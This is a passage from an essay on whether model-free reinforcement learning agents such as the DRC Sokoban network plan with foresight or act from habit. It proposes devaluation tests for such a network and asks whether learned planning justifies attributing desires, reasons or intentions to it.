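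Han and colleagues simulated devaluation in deep reinforcement learning agents by switching the goal image, and agents with less training adjusted at once. This is a real devaluation test, but the designers built in both the world model and the input for the goal, so the result does not show that a model-free network would develop anything similar. The switch also gave the agent a new goal, so it did not have to work out that the old one had lost its value.

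Older simulations have the same limitation. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, for example, tested a model that already contained a habitual and a goal-directed process. Its simulated agent earned a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then entering a food magazine, until the food became poisonous and was worth −1. Nobody appears to have published a devaluation test on the DRC.

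### A test for a Sokoban network

Researchers could run such a test on a new network with the DRC's design. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes three-phase experiments in which subjects learn a task, learn that an outcome has changed in value, and are then tested. In a simple version for Sokoban, each level would have one box, a red target and a blue target, and would end when the box reached either target.

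1. **Learning.** Train the network until it reliably solves these levels, with red worth 4 points and blue worth 2. Confirm that it usually pushes the box to red when the routes are equally long.
2. **Revaluation.** Make two copies of the network. Train one copy in tiny rooms where a box stands next to a red target and pushing it on now earns nothing. Train the other in the same kind of room with a green target, which never appears in the main levels. The second copy has the role of the control animals in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, which undergo a similar procedure with a different food.
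3. **Test.** Fix the weights of both copies and return them to full levels, starting many pushes away from both targets. Record the first push that commits the box to one target, before any reward arrives.

It would count as evidence that the network represents the value of its goals if the copy that learned about red switched to blue from the first push and the other copy did not switch. If the first copy had only learned not to push a box onto a red square, it would probably push the box most of the way to red and then stop. An early switch would suggest that red's new value had affected the choice of route. Researchers would also have to check with probes that the network still represented the red target and a possible route to it. Otherwise, the training might just have made the network treat red as ordinary floor.

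To keep the weights fixed throughout, the researchers can show the worth of each target on the board, for instance as a number of dots. But a network trained with the dots might learn a separate response to each display, just as the foraging agents could learn to look for food whenever their food reading was low. If it did, switching targets promptly when the dots changed would be another trained habit.

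The test should therefore pair values that never occurred together in training and vary the distances to the targets. If each step subtracts 0.1 points and there is no discounting, one extra point justifies up to ten extra steps. The network should choose a target worth 4 points over one worth 3 if the 4-point target is five steps further away, but not if it is fifteen steps further. Correct choices across many new combinations, unlike a single correct switch in response to a familiar display, would be good evidence that the network represents value on a common scale.

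The DRC does not receive its rewards as inputs, but a network that did could also learn about the change through its memory. After a single worthless push onto red in a side room, such a network should avoid red in the main room. The main room should require different moves from the side room, so that a rule such as "don't repeat what just failed" would not give the right answer.

Behaviour alone may still leave the cause unclear. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that the same action can come from habit, goal-directed control or both. The most direct additional test would be to find the activations that track a target's worth and change them while keeping the board and the weights the same. Lowering the worth of red should send the box to blue, and raising it should make the network take a longer route to red. Throughout, a probe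 should still find the red target in its correct location. The cheese vector would have failed this test, because it worked in only one direction and often seemed to remove the cheese from the network's representation.

### The four requirements applied to the DRC

The DRC largely meets the requirement that an agent represent what its actions bring about. It has part of a transition model, and changing a later step of its plan can change what it does now. The DRC does not need a complete model to meet the requirement, and neither does a rat pressing a lever.

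The evidence that the networks represent the value of the outcome is much weaker. The critic estimates only total future reward, and the path activations do not distinguish how good a route is from whether it is possible. A network could have both without separately representing how good it is for a box to be on a target.

The requirement that action depend on both representations is therefore only half met. Many interventions show that the agent's moves depend on its plan, but there is no similar result for value. The critic's output does not reach the policy, and although strengthening a path makes the network more likely to take it, this does not show that the network assigns a higher value to the path's end.

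In the levels with a corridor trap, the agent passes up an immediate point for the near box and later earns 10 for finishing. This doesn't establish that it represents the value of either reward. Neither reward changed during training, so training could have produced a preference for complete solutions without any internal quantity for the 1 or the 10. If the agent compares values, it should take the near point when finishing becomes worthless, but no one has tested this.

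No published experiment has tested whether the agent promptly changes its actions when its evaluation of a target changes but the routes to it stay open. When Taufeeque and colleagues wanted agents with a lower penalty for standing still, they trained new ones, so the new penalty affected behaviour through training. The agent is known to respond to changes in what it can achieve. When a new wall blocks its route, it forms another within a few steps, without retraining. Once a level has become unsolvable, it walks in cycles until time runs out.

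## Where to draw the line between habit and foresight

The DRC learned Sokoban by a model-free method, yet it chooses its moves using routes it has planned in advance. If habit and foresight are opposites, it is hard to say which the DRC shows. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) defines a strategy as model-free if it has no representation of the environment's causal structure. The DRC does not fit this definition, because it acquired part of a transition model during its model-free training.

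### Four criteria

Someone who says that an agent acts from habit could be relying on any of four criteria:

- **Training:** the agent learned from experienced rewards, without a model.
- **Architecture:** its designers gave it no component that serves as a model.
- **Computation:** when it chooses, it does not use predictions of what its actions would lead to.
- **Behaviour:** it does not adjust promptly when an outcome loses its value or when an action leads somewhere new.

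All four criteria give the same result for the simple agent that kept going left after the left outcome had become worthless, but their results differ for larger systems.

| System | Training | Architecture | Computation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table of cached values | Habit | Habit | Habit: reads off a stored number | Habit: has to relearn by trial and error |
| DRC | Habit | Habit | Foresight: builds and revises routes | Mixed: finds a new route around a wall, but nobody has tested a change in value |
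| Leela's policy network | Neither: copied a search | Habit | Foresight in some positions | Unclear: solves long puzzles, but nobody has tested a change in value |
| MuZero | Foresight: learned a model | Foresight | Foresight: searches with its model | Unclear: depends on how soon it relearns its predictions |

The DRC's training and architecture suggest habit, but its computation suggests foresight. They can differ because training that rewards only results can produce either habit or foresight. The architecture criterion misses the DRC's partial transition model because it covers only models that designers build in.

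Leela's policy network doesn't fit either category of training, because it learned by copying the choices of a search. The architecture criterion also gives an odd result. It groups the whole engine with MuZero when the network guides a search, as it normally does, but puts the same network on the other side of the line when the search is switched off, although none of the weights have changed. The computation criterion avoids this problem because it classifies the network by what the network itself does with a position.

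MuZero seems to be a clear case of foresight, but it might still behave as if from habit. Its model predicts rewards based on past experience, and its search looks only a limited number of moves ahead, using a stored estimate for the value of everything beyond. Suppose the search reaches three moves ahead, and a place five moves away has lost its value. The stored estimate still includes the old value, so MuZero would keep heading there until further training corrected the estimate. Collins and Cockburn (2020) point out in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* that planners can save effort by using cached values for part of a calculation. A planner that does this is also somewhat slow to adjust to such changes, as habitual behaviour is.

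### Explicit models that predict badly

An agent can also have an explicit model that is wrong about its environment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three programs that learn explicit models: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. The tasks were deliberately simple and included controlling a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart.

They call a model faithful if its internal representation preserves the full state of the environment and if its predictions agree with what really happens:

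f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

Here f gives the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, r converts a state into the model's internal representation, and f̂ is the model's prediction of the next representation. The equation holds if that prediction matches the model's representation of the actual next state. To test this, the researchers gave each model a recorded series of actions, let it predict the representations for the whole series without correction, and compared them with its representations of the states that followed.

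DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps. In the cart task with image inputs, the predictions of all three programs diverged from what actually happened within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the training of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may allow shortcuts specific to the task, or that their policy and value networks may contain predictive information that makes up for the model's errors. LeWM has no such compensation because it learns its model without rewards and then has to plan with it. Its predictions were too inaccurate for it to earn high rewards.

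Three simple tasks cannot show how common this is, and MuZero was not one of the programs tested. But the results refute the assumption that an agent with an explicit model must succeed because of accurate foresight. The architecture criterion is also vague. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use the term "world model" for predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and several other things.

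### The two-step task

Researchers can apply the behavioural criterion without looking inside the agent. To test people, they have often used the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A participant first chooses left or right. In the original version, left leads to room A 70% of the time and to room B 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. In each room, the participant makes another choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward change slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

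The most informative trials are those in which an unusual transition leads to a reward. Suppose a participant chooses left, ends up in room B, and wins. A model-free learner credits the choice that came before the reward, so it becomes more likely to choose left again. A model-based learner uses the reward to update the value of room B, then works out how best to return there. If both rooms were worth 0.5 and B is now worth 0.6, the first choices are worth:

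Left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The model-based learner therefore switches to right, even though left has just paid off.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network by a model-free method on series of related problems. The network received its observations, its own previous action and the reward that had followed. They then fixed its weights and gave it new problems, including some in which it had to find out which of two levers gave a reward more often. The network tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for the purpose.

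Since its weights could no longer change, the network must have learned through its activations, which carried information from one trial to the next. In a task where the chances of reward sometimes changed quickly and sometimes stayed the same, the network adjusted the rate of this learning to suit the conditions. These rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

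In the two-step task, the network behaved like a model-based learner, in that it tended to switch choices after a reward that followed an unusual transition. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, propose that something similar happens in the brain, where dopamine, a chemical signal linked to reward prediction errors, trains the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system of its own. DeepMind (2018) presented the theory as an explanation of how model-based learning emerges in the brain.

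However, the network could have produced this pattern without planning. Suppose one room is better at any given time, and the two occasionally swap. An agent could keep a running guess about which room is currently better, and training could teach it to go right whenever it guesses B. After an unexpected reward in room B, this agent would go right, as a planner would, but without having to work out where going right leads.

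Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, found evidence for this explanation. They trained recurrent networks on the two-step task and compared their choices with those predicted by several families of algorithm. Model-based algorithms and algorithms that track a hidden state both fitted well overall, but only the hidden-state algorithms gave choice probabilities consistent with the networks' on individual trials. The longer the networks trained, the more closely their activations matched a hidden-state representation. Ji-An and Mattar reported this in a conference abstract and did not study Wang and colleagues' network, so some networks may still plan in this task.

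Animals may use the same strategy. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024), the animals seem to have inferred which option was currently better from where rewards appeared. Experiments that manipulated dopamine indicated that dopamine did not cause them to update this guess.

Collins and Cockburn describe several other ways for a model-free learner to look model-based, such as combining what it sees now with a memory of what it saw before. Conversely, a model-based learner will look model-free if its planning goes wrong. The two-step task is therefore a good way to show that an agent does more than repeat whatever was last rewarded, but it cannot show whether the agent plans.

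The two-step task also gives little information about how a network was trained. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a network with two pathways. One learned a default policy under pressure to stay simple, and the other learned to depart from that default when its goals required it. On the two-step task, the default policy showed the model-free pattern and the other policy showed the model-based one. A single trained network therefore produced both patterns, and its two policies differed mainly in how much complexity training allowed.

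### The successor representation

An agent can pass the standard test of foresight without forming any plans. The successor representation is a record of how often an agent can expect to visit each state after taking a given action. It does not record the order of those visits or the steps that connect them. The agent computes the value of an action by combining this record with how good each state is at present:

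Q(a) = Σ M(a, s) × R(s)

Here M(a, s) is the expected number of future visits to state s after action a, usually with later visits counting for less, and R(s) is the reward in state s.

Suppose turning left leads through corridor L to outcome A, worth 10, and turning right leads through corridor R to outcome B, worth 6. The agent has stored one expected visit each to L and A for turning left, and one each to R and B for turning right. If the corridors are worth nothing and later visits count in full, turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 6.

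If the agent learns that A has become worthless, it recalculates the value of turning left as 0 and turns right at once. It would pass an outcome devaluation test as quickly as an agent with a full transition model.

Now suppose A keeps its value, but experimenters swap the ends of the corridors. They place the agent directly in each corridor, so it learns that L now leads to B and R leads to A. An agent with a transition model can combine this with its knowledge that turning right leads to R, so it turns right to reach A. The agent with the successor representation updates what it expects from inside each corridor, but its record for turning left still includes a visit to A, so it turns left and ends up at B. Only further trips from the starting point, or an additional process that replays old experience, will correct the record.

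The successor representation is hard to classify as habit or foresight. An agent can learn it from experience by correcting prediction errors, much as it learns cached values. An agent that uses it does not plan by the computation criterion, because it predicts what its actions lead to but never represents a sequence of actions. If we classify the agent by its behaviour instead, the result depends on which test researchers choose.

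When a new wall blocks its route, the DRC finds another, but nobody has shown that it responds to a change in what a target is worth. An agent with the successor representation responds promptly to such a change but can fail when the route changes. The comparison is not exact, because the DRC can see the wall on the board, whereas the other agent has to remember what it learned in the corridors. We cannot rank the two agents on a single scale from habit to foresight, because each has an ability that the other lacks or has not been shown to have.

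### Must a capable agent contain a model?

If every sufficiently capable agent had to learn a world model, it would not matter much whether its training method was model-free. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that each state follows from each action in each state. They showed that anyone who can question a sufficiently general agent about its choices can reconstruct such an approximation.

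The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities do not change, and that the agent can fully observe its state. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

The agent must take goals as input and choose its actions deterministically. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals in a fixed order, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

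The proof works by giving the agent goals that force it to choose between two bets. For example, suppose we want to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. The agent can satisfy the goal in either of two ways:

- step left first, then press the lever ten times and have the door open at most k times; or
- step right first, then press the lever ten times and have the door open more than k times.

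A good agent steps towards the more likely alternative. If each press has a 30% chance of opening the door, the chance of at most two openings in ten presses is 38%, so for k = 2 the agent steps right. The chance of at most three openings is 65%, so for k = 3 it steps left. We can infer from the switch at k = 3 that the probability is about 30%, without looking inside the agent.

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the reconstructed one, the theorem guarantees that

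|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition has a probability of 0.3, we can reconstruct that probability to within 0.10 from a perfect agent that can handle 43 sub-goals. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the error bound rises to 0.14. The reconstructed model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

The guarantee does not apply to short-sighted agents, which do not need to learn a model. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent only has to reach goals immediately after its first action, its policy can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

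In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about performance. The researchers could still reconstruct the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can observe only in part. It also reduces the range of goals the agent has to handle, but the agent must still accept many different goals as inputs.

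The DRC therefore falls outside the theorem. Its objective is always to finish the level. We could treat the target positions, which vary between levels, as a kind of goal input, but they specify only where boxes should end up. Nobody can ask the DRC to push a box back and forth twice before finishing, or to visit one corner and then another. Sokoban also breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because some pushes are irreversible. So the theorem does not imply that the DRC has a full transition model, and the partial one researchers found in its weights is consistent with the theorem.

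Even for agents that meet its assumptions, the theorem cannot distinguish habit from foresight. Suppose an agent chose its actions from a table listing the best action for every history and every goal. We could reconstruct the transition probabilities from the right entries, so the table would contain a world model in the required sense, but the agent would act only by looking up entries. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. We have to examine the agent's computation to find out whether it does.

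### Habits without values

Some psychologists also reject the original mapping, but for a different reason. They argue that cached values were never a good description of habit. In an older view, which goes back to William James and Edward Thorndike, people and animals form habits by repeating an action in the same situation, whether or not it is rewarded. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a computational model of this idea. We can write a simple rule of this kind as

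H ← H + α(c − H)

where H is the strength of the habit, and c is 1 if the agent takes the action in that situation and 0 if it does something else. The rule has the same form as the one for cached values, except that the reward r has disappeared.

The two rules make opposite predictions about an agent that keeps repeating an action after its outcome has become worthless. Each repetition lowers the action's cached value, but it would strengthen a habit without values. Such a habit would weaken only if something else made the agent act differently.

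*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes a simulation of an agent with both a goal-directed system and a habit system of this kind. For 1,000 trials, action A earned a reward half the time and action B earned nothing, and then the rewards were swapped. The goal-directed system soon preferred B. The habit system favoured A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time. In this model, the agent forms habits from whatever it does often, including what it does deliberately.

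On this account, model-free and model-based learning both count as goal-directed, because both choose actions by their expected value. Miller and colleagues support this with evidence that habits and goal-directed actions depend on clearly separable brain circuits, whereas model-free and model-based values seem to involve largely the same regions, mostly those associated with goal-directed behaviour.

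Evidence from human behaviour also suggests that repetition matters by itself. Computational modelling in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) suggested that people learned habitual action sequences through repetition alone, and that a habit's strength depended on how often they had performed it. Collins and Cockburn write that people who behave in a more goal-directed way tend to show more model-based control, but that researchers have had trouble finding a similar link between habits and model-free control.

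The original mapping still has some support. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) points out that, on both accounts, people respond to past rewards more than to their current goals. Both also predict that a well-trained animal will keep working for an outcome it no longer values, at least for a while. Ordinary devaluation tests therefore can't show which account is right, because experimenters usually withhold the outcome during the test. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to find out whether repeating an action without reward strengthens or weakens it.

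If Miller and colleagues are right, the look-up table in the first row of the classification is not a good example of habit, because it chooses by comparing values. The DRC is also harder to classify. It did not learn by mere repetition, since rewards determined every change to its weights. But once those weights are fixed, its policy does not need to represent any values. It may predict outcomes without evaluating them. The original mapping had no place for such an agent, because it was based on the assumption that foresight includes representing what outcomes are worth.

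Collins and Cockburn make the more general objection that model-based and model-free learning are not basic components of the mind. Planning requires an agent to represent possible outcomes, represent rewards, keep a goal in memory and select an action. Each of these abilities can fail separately, and some also serve other purposes. If a drug makes someone "less model-based", it may have affected any of them. Networks, too, can have some of the abilities needed for planning without the others.

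### Whether any line remains

There is still a line between habit and foresight after the DRC, because a table of cached values and a network that works out routes differ in ways that researchers can test. Extra time before the first move improves the DRC's play, but it could not improve the choices of a table. Researchers can also change what the DRC does now by changing its representation of a later step, which is impossible with a table because it doesn't represent later steps. The DRC does refute the assumption that model-free training can produce only agents that rely on cached values.

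The difference is more plausibly one of degree. Miller and colleagues suggest that goal-directed decisions lie on a continuum of "model-basedness", and the networks fit this in some respects. The DRC has only part of a transition model, and Leela's look-ahead seems to become less reliable for more distant moves. But there would have to be several scales, because a single score would hide the differences that matter most. An agent can look far ahead along one route, or compare several routes over a short distance. It can respond to a change in value, like the agent with the successor representation, or to a change in the available routes, like the DRC.

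The clearest way to distinguish habit from foresight is by the computation that produces the choice. A choice is habitual if the agent goes from situation to action without predicting what the action would bring about. It involves foresight if the agent represents a predicted consequence, and changing that representation changes the choice in the expected way. The distinction allows for degrees, since predictions can be more or less complete, and it applies in the same way to the DRC, MuZero and a rat at a lever. "Model-free" can still describe how an agent was trained, but we should no longer infer from it how the agent chooses.

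This line is harder to apply to brains than to artificial networks. Behaviour alone often isn't enough to determine which computation produced a choice, as the two-step task shows, and researchers can intervene on an artificial network's activity much more precisely than on a brain's. The line also leaves a borderline case in the successor representation, which predicts consequences without representing the steps that lead to them.

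Habit and foresight can also both operate in a single agent, as they seem to in Leela's forgotten puzzles and in rats that press a lever partly out of habit. We should therefore apply the distinction to particular choices, and sometimes to the separate influences on one choice, rather than to whole agents.

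## Whether learned planning supports attributions of desire

If we distinguish habit from foresight by the computation behind a choice, the DRC often chooses with foresight. It does not follow that the DRC wants anything, because philosophers disagree about what a desire is and how much foresight has to do with it. Philosophers developed most of the relevant theories before anyone decoded a plan from a Sokoban network, so applying these theories to the DRC goes beyond what their proponents have said, and some proponents might reject the results.

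### The argument from model-free training

Someone who accepts the old distinction might dismiss the whole question with a short argument:

1. The DRC learned by model-free training.
2. An agent that learned by model-free training acts only from habit.
3. An agent that acts only from habit has no desires.
4. Therefore, the DRC has no desires.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the Sokoban results refute premise 2. When Bush and colleagues changed where the agent was going to walk later, the agent changed what it did with a box now, which an agent acting only from habit would not do. One counterexample is enough because the premise covers all model-free agents. Many of them may still act only from habit, including any that just look up cached values in a table.

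We can't conclude that the DRC has desires just because it does not act only from habit. Premise 3 makes foresight necessary for desire, but not sufficient. Similarly, if opening a safe takes both a key and a code, having the key isn't enough to open it. To infer desire from foresight, we would need another premise, that every agent that chooses with foresight has desires. The Sokoban experiments do not support that premise, because they were tests for plans.

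They do not test premise 3 either. Anyone who thinks desire does not require foresight would reject the argument regardless of what researchers found inside the networks.

### Acting for a reason

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, whether or not they plan ahead. He argues that those which search forward using a model of the environment are also capable of what we may reasonably call action for reasons.

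Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains what minimal agency could be. On this account, an agent responds selectively to its inputs because of what it has learned. Its learning is also sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the effects of its outputs on its later inputs influence the learning, and that the learning serves to improve results over a whole episode.

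Even a table of cached values can meet this condition. Suppose turning left earns 1 point, while turning right earns nothing but leads to a second move worth 10. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the second move has a stored value of 1 after the first trip to the right. On the next trip, this raises the stored value of turning right from 0 to 0.1 × (0 + 1 − 0) = 0.1. After enough trips, the agent will prefer right to left because of what turning right leads to, even though it has no record of what that is.

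Butlin contrasts such agents with AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs. During training, AlexNet received the correct label for each picture, and its answers did not affect which picture came next. It therefore could not learn to choose an answer for its later effects.

The DRC easily counts as a minimal agent, and it would even if it had learned only rules of thumb. It still counts as one when its weights are fixed after training, because Butlin classifies outputs by how the system came to produce them. A related objection is that acting requires reasons, and having reasons requires understanding. *Interrogating artificial agency* traces this objection to standard models of agency. One possible reply is that primitive actions may require neither reasons nor understanding.

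Learned planning might add the ability to act for reasons. The DRC has only part of a transition model, and it is disputed whether the way it selects routes counts as search. Whether the DRC acts for reasons depends on why having a model should matter for doing so.

Plausibly, an agent acts for a reason only if it takes that reason into account. If an agent pushes a box to the right because this leads to a target, the fact that it leads there has to affect the choice. It does in the DRC, where the activation for a route weakens when the route runs into a wall, and the agent then pushes the box another way. It is hard to see why it should also matter whether the designers built a separate component to serve as the model. We accept that a person turned left because the road ahead was closed without asking whether her knowledge of the streets occupies its own part of the brain. The argument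 therefore seems to require only that the network performs the computation, not that it has an explicit model.

A better objection is that the DRC may be able to use its knowledge for only one purpose. Someone who knows that a bridge is closed can use that fact for different aims, avoiding the bridge when she is late for work and going there when she wants a quiet place to fish. The DRC's path channels, by contrast, do not separate what is possible from what the network favours. Nobody has shown that the network can use its knowledge of pushing boxes for anything other than getting them onto targets.

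This counts against treating the DRC's reasons as very similar to ours, but flexibility comes in degrees. The network uses the same kernels wherever the targets are, even on boards it has never seen. It seems fair to say that the network routes single boxes for reasons, though very simple ones. We can't yet say the same about the order in which it moves the boxes, because nobody knows what determines that order.

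There is a modest case that the DRC also meets the standard in *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), which holds that the essential property of agency is the ability to form counterfactual models of what one's actions would lead to. When the network represents a route and then suppresses it, it has represented a route it could have taken but didn't.

Leela is a more difficult case. Butlin denies that a network becomes an agent through supervised learning of another agent's choices, even if it copies them perfectly, because this training is not sensitive to the consequences of those choices. Leela's policy head learned in much the same way, from the search's visit counts. Butlin also argues that if a language model learned to look ahead to possible later words only to predict the next word better, this would not be agency. Leela's look-ahead appears similar, since training rewarded the policy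 head only for matching the search in the present position.

However, the search that Leela learned to imitate relied on the network's own estimates, and its moves during self-play determined which positions came next. Leela's training as a whole was sensitive to the consequences of moves, even though the training of its policy head was not. The network that Miłosz and colleagues trained further on the results of its own moves would meet Butlin's condition more clearly.

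On this account, a lookup table without foresight can be an agent, while a network that looks ahead might not be. Some people will take that as a reason to define action by the reasoning done at the moment of choice. Butlin objects that such accounts have trouble separating AlexNet from DQN, a model-free program that plays Atari games, because neither does much reasoning before producing an output. The Sokoban results make this definition a little more attractive, since they show that a model-free network can do such reasoning, but they don't answer Butlin's objection about DQN.

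### Desire without foresight

To take what Dennett called the intentional stance is to predict a system's behavior by asking what it would do given certain beliefs and desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes his criterion, on which anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system by definition. The criterion doesn't depend on what happens inside the system.

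By that standard, the DRC probably qualified in 2019, before anyone had decoded its plans. An observer who knows where the walls are and assumes the DRC wants the boxes on the targets can predict much of what it does.

Learned planning changes which desires we should ascribe. When an agent would fall into a corridor trap by going for a quick point, a few thinking steps are enough to change its plan, although the points stay the same. It therefore makes more sense to ascribe a single desire to finish the level, with a plan that was mistaken at first, than to say that the agent cares more about the quick point than about finishing. Bennett pointed out that we can work out what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks. This applies here too, and decoding a network's plan is a way of finding out something like what it thinks.

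Dennett's standard requires that attributing desires let us predict behaviour "voluminously". This is a good answer to the objection that the standard is too easy to meet, since we can also say that a sunflower wants light. Saying so lets us predict little except that the flower will turn, so we lose nothing by saying that it turns towards light. If we say that a network wants to get boxes onto targets, we can predict its behaviour on thousands of unfamiliar levels, and no equally short description seems to do as well.

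A more serious difficulty is that attributing this desire to the DRC sometimes leads to the wrong prediction. An agent that wanted to finish as soon as possible would choose the shorter of two routes, but the DRC sometimes keeps the longer one because that route's activation is stronger. We can explain this by how paths grow in the network, but not by the desire. Dennett could accept this, because a way of predicting behavior can be useful without being perfect. But it will disappoint anyone who hoped that a successful attribution would identify a real state in the network.

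List notes that many people find Dennett's account too dependent on the interpreter. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent. For free will, he adds further conditions, including that the system's intentional states be the difference-making causes of its actions. The Sokoban interventions would be the right kind of evidence that the DRC's plans meet this causal condition, because changing a plan changes the move. They would not show that a desire meets it, because nobody has found a state representing the outcome's value that could be changed.

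#### Reward in place of action

Haas's *Reinforcement learning* describes the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire, on which wanting something for its own sake means using one's capacity to represent it to make it count as a reward. A football fan wants her team to win if her representation of the win makes it a reward for her, even if she has no plan for bringing it about.

The DRC does not fit this theory well. During training, the game program checked the board and issued the points, so the network's representation of a box on a target played no part in turning that event into a reward. Haas explains that designers can give artificial agents rewards, whereas animals receive only sensations and must assign rewards to them. We could treat the game's scoring program as part of the agent, but then the agent would seem to have desires only during training, because no reward influences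 the network once its weights are fixed.

Planning makes no difference to this result. On Schroeder's theory, a table of cached values that is still learning would be a better candidate for having desires than a fixed network that plans twenty moves ahead. Schroeder developed the theory for creatures with brains, with particular attention to the dopamine system. He and Nomy Arpaly compare their identification of desire with states of the reward system to the discovery that water is H2O. It is unclear what would count as the same kind of state in an artificial network, so the strange result may come from applying the theory beyond the cases it was developed for, rather than from a flaw in the theory.

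Schroeder's theory also covers only what we want for its own sake. Haas's alternative, the valuational theory, covers desires for means as well. On this theory, to desire something is to unconsciously attribute reward or expected value to it. Grinding coffee beans may not be rewarding, but it has expected value because it leads to a cup of coffee, so someone can want to grind them.

The DRC's critic computes an expected value for the present situation, not for an outcome the network is considering, and its output does not affect the agent's moves. An agent that uses a table of cached values assigns an expected value to each action and chooses by comparing them. It therefore seems to satisfy the valuational theory more clearly than the DRC does, although it is the standard example of an agent without foresight.

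Haas goes further and suggests that we may eventually want to replace desire with reward and expected value. This would let us describe what is known about the DRC without arguing over whether the word "desire" applies.

Replacing "desire" with "value" risks losing track of what a desire is for. Wanting water differs from wanting food even if both are worth the same, and a cached value does not preserve the difference. Haas can keep the difference by attaching the value to a represented outcome. But researchers have yet to find that attachment in the DRC, so replacing the word does not remove the problem.

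#### Intent without planning

An agent might intend an outcome without having planned it, though people usually connect intent with planning. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent without mentioning plans. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if, with that outcome guaranteed, a different action would be just as good for the agent. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

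The definition suggests that, in a corridor trap, the agent pushes the near box aside to keep the corridor open. If the corridor were certain to stay open, pushing the box straight onto its target would be at least as good. Researchers could test this by adding a second entrance to the corridor and seeing whether the agent stops making the detour.

A tabular model-free agent could also count as having intentions. Suppose it goes left to get outcome A, and we arrange for going right to produce A as well. After relearning, it should treat the two directions as equally good. This fits the view that intent requires only behaviour that depends on its results in the right way, without planning or a causal model of the world.

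The main difficulty is the need to relearn when the environment changes. Ward and colleagues define intention both in terms of the agent's subjective model of the world and in terms of its behaviour. They prove that the two definitions are equivalent if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only to gain utility. These conditions roughly require the agent to respond optimally to such changes. A table with fixed values does not respond to them, while the DRC responds to many of them but not always optimally, so its behaviour could mislead us about what it intends.

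The subjective definition also makes foresight relevant again. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill him in that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. To apply the same standard to a network, we need to know which outcomes it represents its actions as leading to. Plans decoded from the DRC give us part of this information, so learned planning helps us decide which outcomes the network intends, even if intent itself does not require planning.

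### Planning without desire

A car's navigation system plans a route, compares journey times, and changes the route when a road closes, but hardly anyone believes that the system wants to arrive. If planning were enough for desire, we would have to say that it does, so a planner must need something else to have desires.

The best candidate is a value that the agent places on the outcome and can revise, as the rats revised the value of their food after it made them ill. The navigation system has a destination but no representation of why reaching it would be good. The evidence that the DRC meets this requirement is weaker than for any of the other requirements drawn from the animal experiments.

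One could defend attributing desires to the DRC by arguing that a desire need not be revisable. A parent's desire for her child to live may stay just as strong whatever she learns, but it is still a desire. An agent that has only ever had one goal also has no use for a measure of how good that goal is. Its desire might consist in how it is built to act, without any separate representation of value. Some philosophers define desire this way. On the action-based theory, as Haas describes it, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. On that theory, the DRC wants boxes on targets, and its planning makes this disposition more robust because it can find a new route when a wall blocks the old one.

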